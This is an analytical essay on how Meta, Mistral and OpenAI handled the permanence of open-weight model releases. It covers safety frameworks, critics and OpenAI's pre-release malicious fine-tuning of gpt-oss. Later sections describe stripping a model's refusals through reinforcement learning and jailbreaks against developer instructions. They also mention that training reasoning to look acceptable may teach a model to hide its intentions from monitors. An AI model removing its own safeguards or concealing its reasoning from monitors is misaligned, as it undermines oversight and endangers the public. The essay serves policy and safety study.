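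Under Section 4, Meta weighs benefits as well as risks when it decides how to develop and release any model below the critical level. It accepts that this involves subjective judgement, and that risks and benefits "emerge gradually, and often on different time horizons". If risks emerge gradually, a developer learns about many of them after the release decision, which it can then revise only if it hosts the model. This is a good reason to give permanence some weight, but Meta did not connect gradual emergence with permanence.

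In section 5, Meta promises to observe models in use, update the Framework and keep working on three areas of research, including "post-release monitoring of open source AI models". This is the closest Meta comes to naming permanence, since it implies that the company needs better ways to see what happens to a model after people download it. Monitoring would let Meta detect a problem but not fix it. In the body of the Framework, Meta never states that it cannot recall published weights, and it uses the word "irreversible" only for catastrophic harm.

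### When outsiders raise the rating

Suppose Meta rates a model moderate risk and publishes its weights in April. In Meta's tests, the model gave novices little help with laboratory work because it could explain the theory but could not interpret photographs of a failed experiment. In September, a university group fine-tunes a copy on laboratory images and runs a trial in which novices using it do far better than a control group. The group reports the result to Meta.

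Under section 5, Meta "may choose to reevaluate certain models", so it is free to do nothing. If it does reevaluate the model and now rates its risk as high, the table requires Meta not to release it, to limit access to a core research team and to add mitigations until the risk is moderate again. Meta cannot do any of this to the copies people have downloaded since April.

If Meta rated a model "Do not release" after publishing its weights, it could still hold back unpublished models, such as a larger one from the same family, and that might matter a good deal. But the rating would have no effect on the copies already released.

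A mistaken release could make the next similar release easier to approve. Meta measures uplift against existing AI models, which by September include the April model. A successor with the same dangerous ability might therefore provide little additional uplift and be rated moderate. If later work showed that the April model enabled the whole scenario, the outcome might also stop being "net new", and Meta wrote that it might remove outcomes that no longer meet its criteria. The framework's wording allows this reading, though Meta need not adopt it and probably would not after such a scare.

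Meta could have avoided all this by running in March the test that the university ran in September. The Framework allowed the test but did not require it.

### Critics

Three days after the Framework came out, the US advocacy group Center for AI Policy published *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), which welcomed Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release. It called this "a refreshing concession" after Meta's long campaign for open-source AI, though it noted that Meta had already promised in Seoul to set thresholds. It then made four objections.

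The group found it strange that Meta covered only misuse, when experts expected 2025 to bring many more AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. It also found the word "uniquely" unclear, and asked whether a model would still count if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same. The glossary partly answers this question and, as the critics feared, a model is not critical if the scenario would happen anyway.

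The Center for AI Policy also objected that a model must have all the abilities a scenario requires before it crosses a threshold. This is slightly too strong, because Meta looks for the full set only in its first round of tests, to decide whether to investigate further, and a model can reach the high level just by improving performance on key tasks. But a model that lacks one ability may never get the closer study that would show how much it helps with the rest. The objection is stronger for open weights, because someone else can later supply the missing ability through fine-tuning or another program.

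Finally, the group said that US law did not require Meta to keep its promises. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the policies of twelve developers, found the same weakness across the industry. Its assessors judged the commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or check whether it had kept its word. They calculated that a company adopting all the best practices already in use would score 54%, three times the median. They acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

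Meta anticipated some of these criticisms. It defends its vague thresholds by saying that nobody can yet write meaningful numerical ones. It defends their narrowness by arguing that an ability such as advanced knowledge of biology serves medicine as well as weapons, so a threshold based on the ability alone would hold back useful models that pose no catastrophic risk. It adds that a threat scenario covers an essential part of the path to catastrophe, so the catastrophe cannot happen if the model cannot get an attacker past that part.

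That argument from barriers is sound for the model Meta tested, with the tools Meta gave it. For open weights, the argument must also hold for every version other people will make, which is a much larger claim. The Framework's provisions on enhancement are too general to show that Meta had established that claim.

### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in two versions, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025, two months after the Framework. ConductAtlas, an archive of company policies, reproduces a passage of the model card in which Meta describes regular red teaming and work with specialists but gives no risk rating for the models. Meta names three areas of special attention: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; child safety; and help with cyberattacks. This list only partly matches the Framework's scope.

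The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the safety reporting of seven developers in *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). For Llama 4 it found "minimal details" and no numerical results on weapons or cyberattacks. Meta's model card devoted about one page to these risks, compared with eight in Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, sixteen in OpenAI's for o3 and thirty-six in Anthropic's for Claude 4. The Institute recorded that those three companies had classified their models under their own safety frameworks, but recorded no such classification for Meta. Meta still reported more than DeepSeek, another developer of open-weight models, whose report on R1 had nothing on safety tests.

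Fortune (2025) reported similar criticism in April, that the Llama 4 report was short and lacked detail. It was thinner than Meta's account of Llama 3.1. Readers cannot tell from the Llama 4 reporting whether Meta rated the models moderate or how it reached its decision. The Framework may not even have applied. Its introduction covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but its glossary mentions only models that exceed them. If Meta thought Llama 4 only matched its rivals, it could have used the glossary to leave the models out.

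Outsiders could make up for some of this by testing the weights themselves, the advantage of openness that Meta stressed in the Framework. But they could start only once the weights were public, when their results could no longer prevent the release.

To download *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E* from Hugging Face, people must still give Meta their full legal name, date of birth and organisation. The licence lets them pass the model on to others if they include a copy of the terms, so Meta may have a record only of the first holder of each copy. The termination clause is the same as in earlier Llama licences.

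### The letter of July 2025

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter dated 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that AI systems had begun to improve themselves and that superintelligence, which he did not define, was "now in sight". He wanted to share its benefits as widely as possible, but warned that it would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be rigorous about mitigating them and "careful about what we choose to open source". He then returned to his usual theme, that a free society should empower people as much as possible.

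A year earlier, Zuckerberg had argued that open models would be safer than closed ones. Now he treated openness as something that could add to the danger. The new wording rightly called for care in choosing which models to release, but he did not explain why publishing a model calls for more care than hosting one. The obvious reason was that Meta could not take the weights back.

Zuckerberg may have had other reasons for being careful. Nolan read the letter as a sign that Meta might scale back open releases, and pointed out that publishing a strong model lets rivals copy it and turn it into a commodity. Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that this did not matter to Meta, but a company planning to start selling access to its models could have written the same sentence about being careful. Meta did not immediately answer Fortune's request for comment.

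Zuckerberg did not mention the Framework in the letter, even though it was Meta's existing procedure for deciding what to publish. He opened with systems that improve themselves, a danger for which the Framework had no outcome or threshold. Its closest provision was an instruction to consider automated AI research as a way of enhancing a model for cyberattacks or weapons.

### The version of April 2026

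Meta replaced the Framework after fourteen months, on 7 April 2026, with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The company presented the new version the next day in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), along with a safety report on its hosted model Muse Spark.

In the new table, "Stop development" became "Develop with Mitigations", "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations" and "Release" became "Deploy". This does not amount to abandoning Meta's promise to withhold dangerous models, because the 2025 version already allowed Meta to release a high-risk model once mitigations had reduced its risk to moderate. Still, withholding was the default under the old label and now sounds like an exception.

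Elsewhere, Meta tightened its rules. To reach the high level, a model now needs only to "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in it. Meta added loss of control as a third area of risk and named the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as the people who decide. It also reworded "net new" to compare an outcome with what people could do without general-purpose AI. This removes the problem of the successor in the example above, because a danger can now count as new even if a public model already poses it.

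Some of the framework's thresholds are now numerical. In the cyber tests, a model is rated moderate risk or lower if it scores below 75% in every category of simple hacking challenges, where success means solving a challenge at least once in ten attempts. A model that scores 75% or more in any category is provisionally rated high risk until it has gone through harder tests, and Meta will not deploy it in the meantime.

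The most important change for open weights concerns fine-tuning. When Meta considers publishing a model's weights, it now trains the model further in the dangerous field to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it, much as the university group in the example did after release. Meta also assumes that attackers can change an open model's behaviour by training it, and it tests its safeguards with such attackers in mind. Its stated concern is that attackers can retrain the weights, rather than that Meta cannot withdraw them.

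On a strict reading, the framework comes close to restoring "do not release" for dangerous open models. Meta's example of an acceptable safeguard against biological misuse is a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a standard test, and 40% of the time under typical attacks. A hosted model can keep meeting that standard, but fine-tuning can remove an open model's refusals, so refusals should not be enough to lower its risk level from high to moderate. Meta also requires mitigations "throughout the model lifecycle" for any model that reaches a threshold. In an open model, only safeguards that users cannot remove would last that long.

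## Mistral's case for open release

Meta trained its chat models to refuse harmful requests. Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023 by former DeepMind and Meta researchers, did not do this with its first model. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that whoever built a product with the model was responsible for safety.

### Mistral 7B, September 2023

Mistral first published the 7B weights through a Twitter post that contained only a magnet link, a string of text that lets BitTorrent users find one another's copies of a file. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot* explained that the file would stay available as long as at least one person kept sharing it, and that nobody could alter it. A company that publishes only on Hugging Face can at least delete its own page, but Mistral gave up even that option.

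In the announcement, Mistral (2023) said that people could use the model "without restrictions" under the Apache 2.0 licence. Mistral therefore had no use policy like Meta's to enforce, even against a company it could identify. The 7.3-billion-parameter model also beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark Mistral ran.

Mistral also published a chat version, fine-tuned on public data to show how easily others could do the same. In the announcement, Mistral warned that this version "does not have any moderation mechanism" and invited the community to help build guardrails. 404 Media compared the page with an archived copy and reported that Mistral had added the warning and invitation only after Paul Röttger, a safety researcher, posted some of the model's answers. The model had given him instructions for suicide and for killing one's wife, though it refused some similar requests.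 Röttger mainly objected that Mistral had either run no safety tests or not published the results.

Mistral could correct its web page, but people who already had the file would see the warning only if they went back to look.

Mistral explained its reasons the same day in *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023). It wanted to offer an alternative to an "emerging AI oligopoly" and argued that businesses holding the weights could keep their data private, control their costs, and choose their own guardrails and tone. On misuse, Mistral called open models "precious safeguards", because public institutions and companies could audit them for flaws and use them to detect misinformation. Like Meta's argument from scrutiny, this leaves open who would repair the copies already in use.

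In neither the announcement nor the company statement did Mistral mention that it could not recall the weights.

### Engines and applications

A week later, at a conference in October 2023, Mensch said the missing moderation "was not a mistake", according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He thought the safest approach was to build a model that could answer anything and then instruct it on what not to answer. He compared models to a programming language, which people can use to write malware or ordinary software. He therefore thought "the application maker" was responsible for safe distribution, and that Mistral's duty was to give developers the tools to build guardrails.

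Weeks later, Mistral applied the same argument to the EU's AI Act. Negotiators were considering duties for developers of foundation models, general models that other companies build on. According to Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, opponents of any such rules spoke up on 9 November in a committee of the Council, which represents the member states, and Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Germany, France and Italy proposed leaving foundation models out of the law. In *Protect the EU AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute presumed that they wanted to protect Mistral and its German counterpart, Aleph Alpha.

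In a statement that the programmer Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog on 16 November, Mensch wrote, "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage". He argued that although people can write malware in the C programming language, governments do not regulate C but ban malware and strengthen networks. The Future of Life Institute found the comparison unconvincing because companies such as OpenAI sell access to the model itself, which makes the model a product. That objection is weaker for Mistral 7B, which Mistral gave away.

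Mistral did not get the exemption. The deal negotiators reached on the night of 8 to 9 December included duties for general-purpose models, though lighter ones for many open models. Two days later Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, which rivalled GPT-3.5 on many benchmarks. Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) took the release as a sign of how much the law had left unsettled, including what to do about open models.

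Mensch also argued that there was little danger to regulate. In the spring of 2024 he dismissed worries about open models as a story told by "a fear-mongering lobby" of large companies that wanted rules to squash their rivals, according to DT Next's *Europe's AI 'champion' eyes tech giants in US*. He considered upheaval in jobs a bigger risk. That May, TIME asked whether any capability could make him keep a model behind an API or not deploy it at all. "Not in the foreseeable future," he replied, saying that Mistral's models have predictable capabilities. He saw no risk in open release, "only" benefits.

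Zuckerberg had accepted a month earlier that Meta might one day withhold a model, but Mensch made no such concession about Mistral. He knew that release meant losing control, since he told TIME, in describing a service to customers, that Mistral was more willing than its rivals to deploy technology "in places where we stop having control".

### The holder nobody knows

If a bank builds a customer chatbot on Mixtral and the chatbot starts giving illegal financial advice, the regulator knows the bank and can fine it or order the chatbot offline, and the bank can add a filter overnight. Mensch's division of responsibility works well here. The bank knows far more than Mistral about what its chatbot should not say, and it would be odd to hold Mistral responsible for every industry's rules.

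Someone who downloads the same weights and runs them at home to write blackmail letters is the only application maker, and will not install a filter against themselves. The regulator does not know about them until a victim complains, and Mistral, unlike a host, has no account to close. Regulating applications depends on an intermediary who can prevent misuse, and open weights let an attacker operate without one.

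Mistral's best reply compares models to the C language. After a cyberattack, the police look for the attacker and companies repair their systems, but nobody recalls compilers. Rules for model developers would likewise have done little about the blackmailer, because he could have fine-tuned away any refusals Mistral had trained into the model. On this view, guardrails belong in applications, where they last, while refusals built into published weights mostly inconvenience honest users.

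I think this answer is strong against a demand for refusal training. It is much weaker when the danger lies in what the model can do, because the choice is then whether to publish the model at all, and application makers have no part in that choice. The comparison with C also gets weaker as models improve, because a language model may write a program for someone who could not have written it, while a compiler translates a program that somebody already knew how to write.

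Mistral 7B probably gave such a person little that a search engine would not. In 2023, the argument about responsibility could therefore still hold in the blackmailer's case, but only if combined with Mensch's other claim, that the models were not very dangerous. He never said how capable a model would have to be for that claim to fail.

### What Mistral signed

Mistral signed the same Seoul commitments as Meta in the month of the TIME interview. Signatories promised that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below their thresholds. This promise seems at odds with Mensch's answer to TIME, unless he expected no Mistral model to come near a threshold. The commitments cover the security of unreleased weights but contain no procedure for recalling released ones.

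Signatories were also supposed to publish a safety framework by the summit in France in February 2025. Mistral was not among the twelve companies whose published policies METR compared that year. Mistral may still have had a framework, but Meta's, though vague, was public.

By March 2025 Mensch's view of the AI Act had softened. He called it too focused on technology but "in a workable state", according to Bertuzzi (2025). Four months later Mistral signed an open letter asking the European Commission to pause the law for two years, as MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) reported. Mistral also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the Act, which came out a week after the letter.

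Under the code, signatories must restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its risks are unacceptable, and the Act lets the Commission ask for the same. A company can do this with a hosted model, but not with copies that people have already downloaded.

These duties are in the safety chapter, which the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes as relevant only to providers of models "with systemic risk", not to AI systems. The drafters thus placed the safety duties on models, which Mensch had argued against. But the duties apply only to the most advanced models, and it is not clear that any Mistral model of 2025 was one. Mistral classifies Large 3, its biggest release that year, as a "General Purpose AI Model", without adding "with systemic risk". If Mistral means the legal category, the instruction to recall did not cover Large 3.

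### Why some models stayed closed

Mistral never promised to publish everything. It announced a commercial offering on the day it released Mistral 7B, and in February 2024 it launched Mistral Large, which it sold through its own platform and Microsoft's Azure. When TIME asked Mensch why the strongest models were available only through an API, he said the company had always intended to have leading open models along with "premium features" that people would pay for. He said developers would start with the free models and buy something faster or more capable once they had a real product.

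Mistral released other models on terms between fully open and closed. According to its documentation page *Model weights*, as of October 2025 anyone could download the weights of Mistral Large and Pixtral Large under a research licence, but commercial users had to buy a separate one. Mistral 7B, the Mixtral models and several smaller ones remained under Apache 2.0. On the same page, Mistral explained that its open models "are not tuned for safety", because it wanted users to work out moderation for themselves. It had taken the same position two years earlier, in the argument over Mistral 7B.

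Mensch's reasons for keeping models closed were financial. Permanence may still have played a part, because a company cannot start charging for a copy someone already holds under Apache 2.0. If so, Mistral considered irreversibility when sales were at risk, though Mensch did not put it that way. As a by-product, Mistral kept all the controls of a hosted service over its closed models.

Mistral retired its first model, Mistral 7B, on 30 March 2025. The company's page for the model lists that date and a replacement, and still links to the weights. Retirement requires customers of the hosted version to move to another model, but it doesn't affect people who have a copy.

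### Large 3 and Large 4

On 2 December 2025 Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, with no research-only condition. Mistral had trained the model on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips and claimed that it matched the best open-weight models on general prompts.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 gave Mistral a new argument to make to customers who feared that a foreign government could switch off their AI. Mensch admitted at the time that "we do not yet own the best language models", The Next Web reported. The same article mentioned a study by Estonian researchers that ranked Mistral's top model around 47th of 60 at filtering Russian disinformation, with open-weight models the weakest group. Mistral had claimed in 2023 that institutions could use open models to detect misinformation. The study does not refute this, but it suggests that they would have to do a good deal of work on the models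 first.

Mistral promoted Large 4, a model with about one trillion parameters, for cyber defence. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, described the pitch as aimed at businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's co-founder and chief science officer, said customers had found their access to closed models limited or refused when they wanted to defend themselves.

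Mistral released Mistral Large 4 in stages. According to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, it opened a preview through its API on 6 October 2026, monitored how the model was used and automatically blocked malicious requests. It gave selected security companies and state authorities a separate private API to test the model's cyber abilities in more depth. Mistral planned to publish the weights on 27 October and published them on 29 October.

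During the three-week preview, Mistral had a host's control over the model and could learn from what people tried. It had set the publication date before the preview began, so testers had only those three weeks to find a reason to stop the release.

Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Journal du Net that nobody would ever be able to cut off access, because that is much harder to do with a model whose weights are replicated all over the internet. On the day Mistral released Large 4, CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* quoted him as saying that once the model is out, "it’s impossible to contain access". CNA added that anyone can use the model. Stock concluded that he would not be comfortable in a world without open weights.

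Mistral also conceded that Large 4 could make real attacks easier, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, and said it had adapted the safeguards in response. This contrasts with Mensch's "I only see benefits". The company reported that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest figure it had measured for an open model. In 2023 it had left refusals to the application maker, but now it advertised them as a feature of the weights. The figure does not cover fine-tuned copies, which the licence allows.

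The licence does give Mistral one new source of leverage, because a company that wants to offer Large 4 as a service needs a separate commercial agreement. Mistral should therefore know who the large hosts are and could ask for their help if it found a problem. The model is also too big for a home computer, and the examples in its documentation use eight graphics processors. The blackmailer would have to rent that hardware, but a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service might have its own.

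## What OpenAI said about permanence before and at the release of gpt-oss

When OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, it gave permanence as a reason to keep the model on its own servers. OpenAI (2024) recalled in a comment to NTIA that it could not predict how people would use GPT-3, so selling access through an API felt safer than publishing a model "where access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". OpenAI also wanted the API to help pay for its research. Five years later, it published the weights of gpt-oss, which it could not take back.

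### The 2024 comment to the US government

In March 2024, when NTIA was collecting views on open-weight models, OpenAI expressed support for both open and hosted releases. As an example of what a host can do, it said it had worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If OpenAI had published those models' weights, the hackers could have run them on their own hardware without contacting the company.

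OpenAI argued that a developer should test the versions of an open model that an attacker could create, including by fine-tuning, because malicious users can add abilities just as honest ones can. It also warned that anyone who has the weights can often remove the developer's safeguards. It suggested that if a future model posed severe risks, preparing the outside world might be the way to make its release safer. For example, operators of critical infrastructure could get early access, and companies that make DNA to order could screen requests better.

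At the time, OpenAI considered this mostly a future problem because it did not rate any of its models as especially risky. It also thought that only developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more should have to test for catastrophic risks. The final training run of gpt-oss-120b probably cost far less than that, so OpenAI arguably later held its own model to a stricter standard than it had proposed for others.

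### From a change of mind to a plan

In an online Q&A at the start of 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about publishing weights. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the highest priority, according to a transcript posted by Willison (2025).

*OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) connected the remark to the success of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose open R1 model had shaken the industry that January. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had earlier said it kept its models closed partly because Chinese competitors might use its technology to improve their own.

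On 31 March Altman announced that OpenAI would publish an open-weight model in the coming months. He promised to evaluate it under the company's Preparedness Framework like any other model, and to do "extra work given that we know this model will be modified post-release" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years*). Altman was preparing for what other people might do to the model, and did not yet mention that OpenAI would be unable to respond after release.

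Two weeks later OpenAI updated the framework he had referred to. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with High capability. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

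OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework when choosing which dangers to track, and used the same test of whether a harm is "instantaneous or irremediable". Like Meta's version, the test does not cover whether the developer can withdraw the model. But OpenAI had told NTIA that attackers can remove safeguards from published weights. Together, these two positions imply that a High rating should have nearly ruled out publishing gpt-oss, though OpenAI did not say so in either document.

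### The July delay

OpenAI first planned to release the model in June. It missed that date because of a research result, unrelated to safety, that Altman called "unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*.

On 11 July, the week before the planned launch, Altman announced another delay, this time to run more safety tests and "review high-risk areas". He wrote that he did not know how long this would take. He trusted people to build great things with the model, but "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". In the same post, quoted by Gizmodo, he added, "This is new for us and we want to get it right."

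Aidan Clark, the vice president of research in charge of the open model, made the same point when he said, "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). Deprecating a hosted model means retiring it.

OpenAI had already released the weights of other models, including GPT-2 and the speech recogniser Whisper, so "new" makes sense only if it refers to releasing a model as capable as this one. Altman linked the delay to permanence, which Meta had not done when it held back a version of Llama 2.

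OpenAI released the models on 5 August, about three weeks late.

#### What changed in those three weeks

The clearest change was in the models OpenAI compared with gpt-oss. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched its open model Kimi K2 on the day Altman announced the delay, according to Samaa TV. OpenAI wrote in the model card that it first compared gpt-oss mainly with a version of DeepSeek R1, then added Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking when they came out partway through. If Samaa TV's date is right, OpenAI must have made the Kimi K2 comparison after the delay began.

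The new comparison helped the case for release. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, had found that a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned for harm generally did better than DeepSeek's model on biological tasks. OpenAI then found that the two newer Chinese models were competitive with that version. The delay therefore made gpt-oss look like less of an advance, even if its weights had not changed.

The outside review of OpenAI's tests may also date from these weeks. SecureBio, METR and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them, for instance by adding a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. METR (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days. Counting from the Monday after Altman's post, that period would have ended on 31 July, which is consistent with the delay. But neither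 METR nor OpenAI dated the review, and it may have begun earlier.

OpenAI did not mention the delay in the launch post or the model card. It did not identify the high-risk areas or say which tests it added because of the delay, whether those tests found a problem, or whether it changed the model as a result.

### The model card of 5 August

OpenAI gave its fullest statement on permanence in the introduction to the model card. It wrote that open models have a different risk profile because, once they are released, determined attackers could fine-tune them to get around refusals or to cause harm "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access". The statement covers two of the powers a company keeps when it hosts a model itself, repairing the model and cutting off a user.

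OpenAI responded in part by testing the worst case before release. It quoted its 2024 comment on testing what a malicious party could do to a model, and it trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing and to become as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach High capability. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that, because OpenAI could do little after release, they gave more weight than before to what the model would add to existing tools when judging the results.

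#### Safeguards for others to install

OpenAI also left some of the safety work to the people who would deploy the models. A company that wanted the protections OpenAI builds into its own products would sometimes have to add them itself. OpenAI called the document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build the systems around the model and make their own safety decisions.

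To help developers, OpenAI trained both gpt-oss models to put the instructions of the company running them above those of a user, so that the company could limit what users get. But the models were generally worse at this than o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI conceded that developers might therefore be less able than OpenAI to stop jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) this way. It added that developers could fine-tune the models to resist the jailbreaks they came across.

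OpenAI also avoided training the models to make their written reasoning look acceptable, because a model trained that way may learn to hide its intentions. Developers can therefore monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but OpenAI advised them to filter it before showing it to users.

This arrangement resembles Mensch's view that application makers are responsible for safety, except that OpenAI also trained the models to refuse and tested what they could do with the refusals removed. Both approaches have the same gap, because an attacker running the model alone has no reason to add the safeguards.

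OpenAI could have kept control of gpt-oss as its host for longer by offering the model through its API first. In 2019 it had released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a small version and checking for misuse before releasing the next. It released both sizes of gpt-oss on the same day and said it might consider API support later. The launch post, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), mentions early partners such as Orange and Snowflake, but OpenAI was working with them to learn about practical uses.

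OpenAI also announced a $500,000 prize fund for people who found new safety problems in the models. It promised to publish a report and a set of test data that other developers could learn from. The contest opened at launch, so its findings could not delay the release.

### Why OpenAI published anyway

In the launch post, OpenAI argued that open models would speed up research, complement its hosted products and reach organisations that lacked the money or flexibility to use closed models. Anyone could run the open models on their own machines and adapt them. Chief operating officer Brad Lightcap had given similar reasons in the spring, saying that customers wanted to fine-tune models for special tasks and keep full control of their data (Willison reproduced his statement).

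The same day, OpenAI made a more political case in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025). It described models as a form of soft power and argued that the country whose models spread most widely sets the standards others follow. It also argued that free American models would give undecided governments a reason to build on "democratic AI", and that governments that cannot let data leave the country could run the models domestically.

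Neither document includes the sentence about revoking access. In the launch post, OpenAI did warn that adversaries might fine-tune the models and reported the results of its worst-case test, which it said had "informed" its decision to release. Governments and businesses that read only the announcements would have learned about the danger of modification, but not that OpenAI could do nothing about it afterwards.

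Altman came closest to weighing the harms against the benefits. "We believe far more good than bad will come from it," he wrote on the day of the release, in a post that TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches Its First 'Open' AI Models Since 2019* quoted. He mentioned the model's strong performance on health questions and OpenAI's work on biosecurity risks. He did not explain why he expected "far more" good than bad, or how much harm would have changed his view.

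### Did permanence shape the decision or only the tests?

On the reading most favourable to OpenAI, permanence led it to do safety work before release that it would otherwise have done afterwards. OpenAI had told NTIA that it could learn only so much in a laboratory and relied on watching real use to make its systems safer. It could not do that with gpt-oss, so before launch it tested what an attacker could do with the model. It had described this kind of test more than a year earlier, and Altman had promised extra work in March, so the tests were not an excuse invented in August. The delay also put OpenAI at a disadvantage, since Chinese rivals were releasing strong open models in the same weeks.

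OpenAI's treatment of a hosted product supports this reading. On 17 July, during the delay, it published the safety report for ChatGPT agent, which it was treating as High capability in biology. Its framework allowed it to launch such a product with good enough safeguards, which it could run and update on its own servers. It could not count on safeguards for gpt-oss surviving after release, so it had to show that the model was below High without them.

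Some of the extra work had a precedent, however. OpenAI had already made non-refusing versions of its hosted models, including ChatGPT agent, for testing. Training gpt-oss to be better at dangerous tasks went further and is stronger evidence that permanence changed what the company did.

A sceptic could argue that OpenAI had already decided to publish. Altman announced the release in March, months before the tests were complete, and by 11 July the launch was a week away. OpenAI wrote in the model card that it had compared gpt-oss with other open models "given our plan to release" the weights. It gave its outside reviewers at most 14 business days, and METR did not evaluate whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

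Commercial pressure fits this account too. Goldman called the release "clearly a strategic response" to competition from open models. She also noted that OpenAI declined to compare gpt-oss with DeepSeek or Qwen on ordinary benchmarks. OpenAI did compare them on biological risk, where a strong rival made gpt-oss look safer. Both choices suited the launch, though OpenAI may have had good reasons for them.

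The order of events does not settle the matter, because companies normally plan a product before they finish testing it, and a test can still stop an expected release. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their findings "contributed to" the decision, which is compatible with either account. They also left the final judgement of risk to a wider process that covers threat models, available safeguards and test scores.

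The most useful evidence would be a description, written before the tests, of the result that would have led OpenAI to keep the weights private. METR asked for clear criteria and rated the request highly urgent. OpenAI published expert scores for individual tests but did not explain which of them a model would have to beat to count as High. It later told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

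METR, which was reviewing OpenAI's work under a non-disclosure agreement, had also wanted to describe how the published paper differed from an earlier draft on this point. It removed the passage because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential.

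## OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss before release

OpenAI could not repair gpt-oss after release, so its researchers adversarially fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, beforehand. They called the method malicious fine-tuning (MFT) and published a paper about it on 5 August 2025, the day of the release. The paper compares the fine-tuned model with human experts and other models.

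Eric Wallace and colleagues contrast this with the usual way of judging an open model, by how often the released version refuses unsafe prompts. They cite Meta's Llama 3 paper as an example, which is a little unfair because Meta also ran uplift studies. Wallace called the work a "first of its kind safety analysis" in a post that Infosecurity Magazine reproduced. It may well have been the first such analysis before an open-weight release, but OpenAI had already tried the method on o4-mini, one of its hosted models.

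### The imagined attacker

The attacker in the study understands machine learning, has good training infrastructure, can collect data on the harmful subject and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. The attacker lacks the expertise and computing power to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

That budget could perhaps have paid for the final training run of gpt-oss-120b, which took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, or about $4 million at two dollars an hour. But the attacker would still lack the staff, the data and the lessons from earlier failures that the final run depended on.

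To simulate an attacker, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss with the same training system it uses for its own reasoning models, which few outsiders could match. It also ran gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting throughout.

OpenAI defines High capability in biology as giving novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" that lets them create known biological threats. Testing with an expert attacker is still relevant to this threshold because an expert has to fine-tune an open model only once and can then pass the altered copy to any number of novices. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice would have, and they treat their results as an upper bound on the help a novice could get.

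Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning gpt-oss for ordinary science or security work could unintentionally give it dangerous skills. METR, which reviewed the study, gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. The study did not cover firms with more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined, and OpenAI did not ask METR to consider them.

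### Removing the refusals

OpenAI did most of the adversarial fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes it more likely to produce the kind that score well. In the first stage, the researchers rewarded answers that complied with unsafe prompts. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and with a little adjustment the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

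One of the biology tests asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss-120b scored 0% because it refused every time, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human experts. Some of that gain came from new skill and some from the end of the refusals, so a developer who tested only the released version would have missed ability the model already had.

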